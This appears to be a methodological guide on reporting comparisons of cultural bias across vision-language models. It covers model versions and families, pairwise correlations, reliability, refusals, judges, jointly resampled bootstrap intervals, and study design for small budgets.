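| What to report | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Exact model versions, settings, access route and test dates | Applying a result to a model that has since changed |
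| Number of families as well as models | Counting related models as independent confirmation |
| Score for every culture and model, with intervals | Hiding disagreement in an average |
| Every pairwise ρ | Hiding one outlier or one close pair in a mean |
| Number of distinct cultures | Reading chance agreement on a few cultures as transfer |
| Each model's reliability | Mistaking noise for disagreement |
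| Direction counts | Overlooking a shared gap because the rest of the ranking differs |
| Effect sizes | Treating a 2-point gap and a 40-point gap as the same bias |
| Refusals and unreadable answers, by culture | Comparing models on different sets of pictures |
| Prompts, languages and answer formats | Blaming the model for an effect of the question |
| The automated judge | Mistaking the judge's bias for the models' |
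| Raw responses | Leaving scoring errors impossible to find |

### Versions and families

Some model names refer to different models at different times. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) lists one model under a dated name, claude-3-sonnet-20240229, and another as gemini-1.5-pro-latest, an alias that always points to the newest version. Temperature, which controls how random the answers are, also varied. It was 0.2 for LLaVA-OneVision and 1.0 for Phi-3.5, and that difference alone could make one model's scores noisier than the other's.

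*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) gives a better example, although it uses only text. GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. Chupilkin recorded the exact model names, stopped the routing service from switching hosts, and timestamped every request.

How a model is accessed can also matter. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) tested closed models through the API because the researchers' chat accounts contained earlier conversations about the illusion.

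A comparison should report the number of families alongside the number of models. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026), which is about language bias rather than cultural bias, describes its panel as five models from three families. Five models make ten pairs. If two of those pairs were within a family and correlated at 0.9, and the other eight correlated at 0.4, the mean correlation would be 0.5, which overstates the agreement between families.

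### Scores and correlations

In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had one text model from each of seven families score 1,946 company earnings calls on thirteen measures, such as sentiment and political risk. For each measure they report the lowest, mean, median and highest of the 21 pairwise correlations, and they publish heatmaps showing every pair. Readers need the individual pairs because very different patterns can give the same mean. In the text-only study of Chinese regions, only the full matrix shows that the mean ρ of 0.60 for education decisions came from five models that agreed closely and one that agreed with none of them.

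A comparison should report how many distinct cultures it covers. Chupilkin scored 197 countries and territories by averaging the results for their official languages, so those with the same official languages got the same score. When Chupilkin merged these duplicates, the scores' correlation with public views of Russia rose from 0.57 to 0.64.

Direction counts are most useful when there are too few cultures for ρ to be significant, as with the three income levels that Howard and colleagues compared.

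Studies need to report effect sizes as well as ρ, because models can agree on an order while giving very different scores. When seven models scored the uncertainty expressed in the earnings calls, their average had a reliability of 0.90 for ranking the calls but only 0.65 for the level of the scores.

### Prompts, judges and missing answers

A prompt can help one model and not another. In *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026), models had to learn a new visual concept from one positive example and a few negative ones. GPT-6.1 Terra's balanced accuracy was 0.71 with one of two prompts ("bare" and "axes") and 0.89 with the other, while Qwen3-VL-8B's was about 0.57 with both, so the gap between the models was 14 or 32 points depending on the prompt. If a prompt can also help with some cultures more than others, it can change the rankings.

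*CREATE* (2026), which tests creativity with picture puzzles, names the model that wrote the candidate puzzles and the one that judged the answers. Both are Gemini models, and one of the models tested, Gemma 4, is also from Google. Readers can spot a possible conflict like this only if the study names its judge.

Guey and colleagues suggest recording a refusal as a separate outcome, "declined", next to the bias score. Counting a refusal as neutral would treat it as a measurement of zero bias, so a model such as Gemma 4, which refused nearly every question about values, would look like the fairest on the panel.

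Studies should also publish the number of usable answers behind each score. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a text-only study, counted a question only if the model had first answered it correctly, so the number of questions varied by model and language. The tables give rates and intervals but not these counts, and the paper acknowledges that this limits what readers can conclude from the smaller groups.

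Unusable answers can also look valid. In Boustanifar and Mansouri's data, only 98 of 177,086 scores were unreadable, but Claude and Qwen gave more than 99% of the calls a political-risk score of exactly zero. Boustanifar and Mansouri left both models out of that comparison.

Their study also shows why raw responses are worth publishing. One measure asked the models to count specific details, such as names and dates, and divide the total by the text's length. The average ρ was only 0.23. Because the models had also reported their counts, Boustanifar and Mansouri could trace much of the disagreement to very inaccurate estimates of the text's length. When they substituted the true length, the average ρ rose to 0.47.

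### Intervals when all models see the same pictures

If every model sees the same photographs, an unusually hard one can lower all their scores at once. An interval for ρ has to allow for this. The usual tool is the bootstrap, which redraws the data at random many times and records how much the result changes. For a comparison of models, the steps are:

1. For each culture, draw as many images as the study used, with repeats allowed. If the study shows the same person in several settings, draw whole sets of pictures instead.
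2. Use the same draw for every model. Each image brings along all its answers, including those to other prompts, repeated answers, refusals and judges' scores.
3. If the questions are a sample of many possible wordings, redraw them too, once for all models and cultures.
4. Recalculate the culture scores, the rankings and every pairwise ρ.
5. Repeat this several thousand times. For each pair of models, the middle 95% of the values is the interval.

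Resampling separately for each model would treat the models as if they had seen different images. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026), a study of image descriptions, avoids this by resampling whole images along with every sentence written about them. *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026), which is text-only, resamples test questions together with all the models' results. Its models agreed so little on individual questions that keeping their results together barely changed the intervals. But researchers can't know that in advance, and the method works however strongly the models' answers are related.

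Chupilkin's bootstrap is a good model for studies with several sources of noise. Its twenty statements form ten pairs, each with a pro-Russian and a pro-Ukrainian statement on the same topic. Each of 10,000 rounds resamples the ten topics, with the same draw for all models and languages, and then separately resamples the ten repeated answers to each statement. Countries that share a language also share that language's draw, so their scores move together. A study of images would resample photographs instead of topics, with a separate draw for each culture.

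Chupilkin gives intervals for the correlations with opinion polls, United Nations votes and aid, but not for the correlations between models, which ranged from 0.59 to 0.76. The same 10,000 rounds could be used to calculate those intervals too.

These intervals can be lopsided. For the correlation of 0.57 with public opinion, the interval runs from 0.44 to 0.62, so it extends much further below the estimate than above it. This is probably because each redrawn data set contains the original noise plus the noise from redrawing, which weakens the correlation. When reliability is low, most of the redrawn correlations can fall below the observed ρ, so their median is worth publishing too.

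A bootstrap interval also reflects only the variation in what is resampled. Chupilkin resamples the statements but keeps the countries fixed, so the intervals show how much the result might change with other statements, not with other countries. A study that makes a claim about cultures in general also needs the wider interval based on the number of cultures.

Comparing many models produces many confidence intervals, and some will miss the true value by chance. Eight models make 28 pairs, so on average about 1.4 of the 95% intervals will miss it. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), a study of image generators, calculates intervals that hold for a whole group of 36 estimates at once.

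### When to separate the pairs

Studies should report within-family and between-family pairs separately whenever a panel has two models from one family. A reader who wants to know whether a bias carries over to another developer's model needs only the between-family figure. If models from two families share a language model or an encoder, studies should mark that pair as related.

A comparison of closed and open-weight models needs at least two of each, all from different families, so that it includes closed pairs, open-weight pairs and mixed pairs. To test whether models with the same kind of access agree more than mixed pairs do, researchers can shuffle the labels "closed" and "open-weight" and count how often a random division gives at least as large a difference. Two closed and two open-weight models allow only three divisions, so p can't fall below 0.33. Three of each allow ten, for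 a minimum of 0.10. It takes at least seven models, for example three closed and four open-weight, before p can fall below 0.05. With fewer models, it is better to list the pairs and make no claim about access.

To show that two groups are alike, researchers have to say in advance how small a difference would be unimportant, and then test whether the true difference is smaller. Failing to find a difference isn't enough. Guey and colleagues ran such a test on the average gender bias of American and Chinese text models, measured on a scale from −1 to 1. The averages were +0.03 and +0.02. The groups counted as equivalent within a margin of 0.1 (p = 0.044) but not within 0.08 (p = 0.084). They published both results, so readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the margin.

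### An invented example

The names and numbers in this example are invented. Four models identify the culture shown in 200 photographs from each of eight cultures. Alder-8B and Alder-30B are open-weight models from one family, Birch is an open-weight model from another, and Cedar is closed. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

| Culture | Alder-8B | Alder-30B | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
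| A | 78 | 84 | 75 | 90 |
| B | 74 | 85 | 80 | 93 |
| C | 71 | 78 | 64 | 94 |
| D | 66 | 75 | 77 | 88 |
| E | 63 | 70 | 70 | 92 |
| F | 60 | 71 | 60 | 87 |
| G | 52 | 62 | 67 | 91 |
| H | 41 | 50 | 49 | 89 |

The next table gives ρ for each pair. The last column gives each model's reliability, estimated from the spread of its scores and the sampling error from using 200 photographs.

| | Alder-30B | Birch | Cedar | Reliability |
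|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder-8B | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| Alder-30B | | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Birch | | | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| Cedar | | | | 0.29 |

An author could defend these three sentences:

> All four models were less accurate on culture H than on culture B. The gap was 31 to 35 points in the three open-weight models and 4 points (95% interval −2 to 10) in Cedar. The two Alder models ranked the eight cultures almost identically (ρ = 0.95), but their agreement with Birch's ranking was moderate and uncertain (ρ = 0.71 and 0.69, with intervals from about 0 to 0.94). Cedar's scores were too close together to show whether it ranks the cultures differently.

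It would overstate the same data to write, "Cultural bias transfers across vision-language models (mean ρ = 0.56), but closed models have a pattern of their own."

The mean includes the pair of Alder models and falls to 0.49 without it. "Closed models" refers to Cedar alone. Because Cedar's reliability is low, even a model with exactly the same true ordering would be expected to correlate with it at only about 0.5, so values of 0.26 to 0.40 are not evidence of a separate pattern. The overclaim also omits the clearest difference in the data, which is that Cedar's accuracy varies by 7 points across the cultures, while the other models' accuracy varies by 31 to 37.

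### A ρ of 0.94 that compares something else

Even a correctly reported ρ can mislead readers who don't know which rankings it compares. *VULCA-BENCH* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports ρ = 0.94 for five vision-language models that wrote about art from several cultures. This ρ compares two rankings of the models by overall score, one on a balanced subset of 336 artworks and one on the full collection of 7,410. It means that the small test ranks the models much as the large one does, but readers could easily mistake it for evidence that the models share a cultural bias.

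In the published rankings, only GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 swap places (third and fourth), which gives ρ = 0.90. With five models and no ties, ρ can only change in steps of 0.1, so 0.94 can't come from a single pair of rankings. It may be an average over resamples.

The paper also reports a correlation of 0.96 "across cultures", which compares how scores fall in each culture from easy visual description to difficult philosophical interpretation. It shows that the same kinds of question are hard in every culture, not that the same cultures are hard for every model.

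To measure transfer, Yu, Yang and colleagues would need each model's score for each of the seven cultures in the subset, which would give ten correlations between models. These would be noisy because a score based on one culture's 48 artworks would have a margin of error of about 13 points, compared with about 4.8 for a model's overall score. The paper recommends balanced samples and separate intervals for each culture.

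### When models disappear and money runs out

A developer can change or withdraw a closed model, and then nobody can repeat the test. If the responses were saved, other researchers can still rescore them with a new judge, but they cannot ask the old model new questions. Including at least one open-weight model helps because a later team can run the identical model again. If that model gives the same ordering as before, the later team's test is probably comparable, and a new ordering in the latest closed model is more likely to be a real change.

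Cost also limits panels. Cherep and colleagues ran more than 2.5 million trials with credits donated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which developed three of the four models tested. *What Makes a Gavagai?* tested closed models with only two of its six prompts because of the cost. Open-weight models need hardware instead. *CREATE* ran six of them on graphics processors with 40 GB of memory each, and the two largest needed two processors.

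Small teams can save money by using fewer images. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) tested four models on the same 100 or so questions per benchmark. It states that the small sample widened the intervals but made it possible to test every model under every condition.

When a study compares how models order cultures, it is usually better to cut images per culture than to cut cultures. Suppose a team is limited to 1,000 images, true accuracy varies between cultures with a standard deviation of 10 points around 70%, and two models' true orderings correlate at 0.7.

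| Design | Reliability | Expected ρ | ρ needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cultures, 100 images each | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 20 cultures, 50 images each | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.45 |

The second design gives a lower ρ but a better chance of detecting the agreement. Reducing the number of images much further would make the individual scores too imprecise, since even with 50 images an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of 6.5 points.

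The following minimum for small teams is a proposal, not an established standard:

1. Test four models from four families, two closed and two open-weight, and record the exact versions and dates.
2. Use 20 cultures with 50 images each, and show every model the same images.
3. Ask each question in two formats, so that each model's agreement with itself can serve as a baseline.
4. Publish all 80 culture scores for each format, the six correlations with jointly resampled intervals, the four reliabilities, and the refusals by culture.
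5. Release the raw responses, with a script that recalculates the main results from them. Guey and colleagues provide one.

This comes to 8,000 answers, about as many as Guey and colleagues collected for their gender tests. That is enough to detect fairly strong agreement between two models, but a true correlation of 0.3 would usually go undetected. Four models are also too few to compare closed models with open-weight ones.
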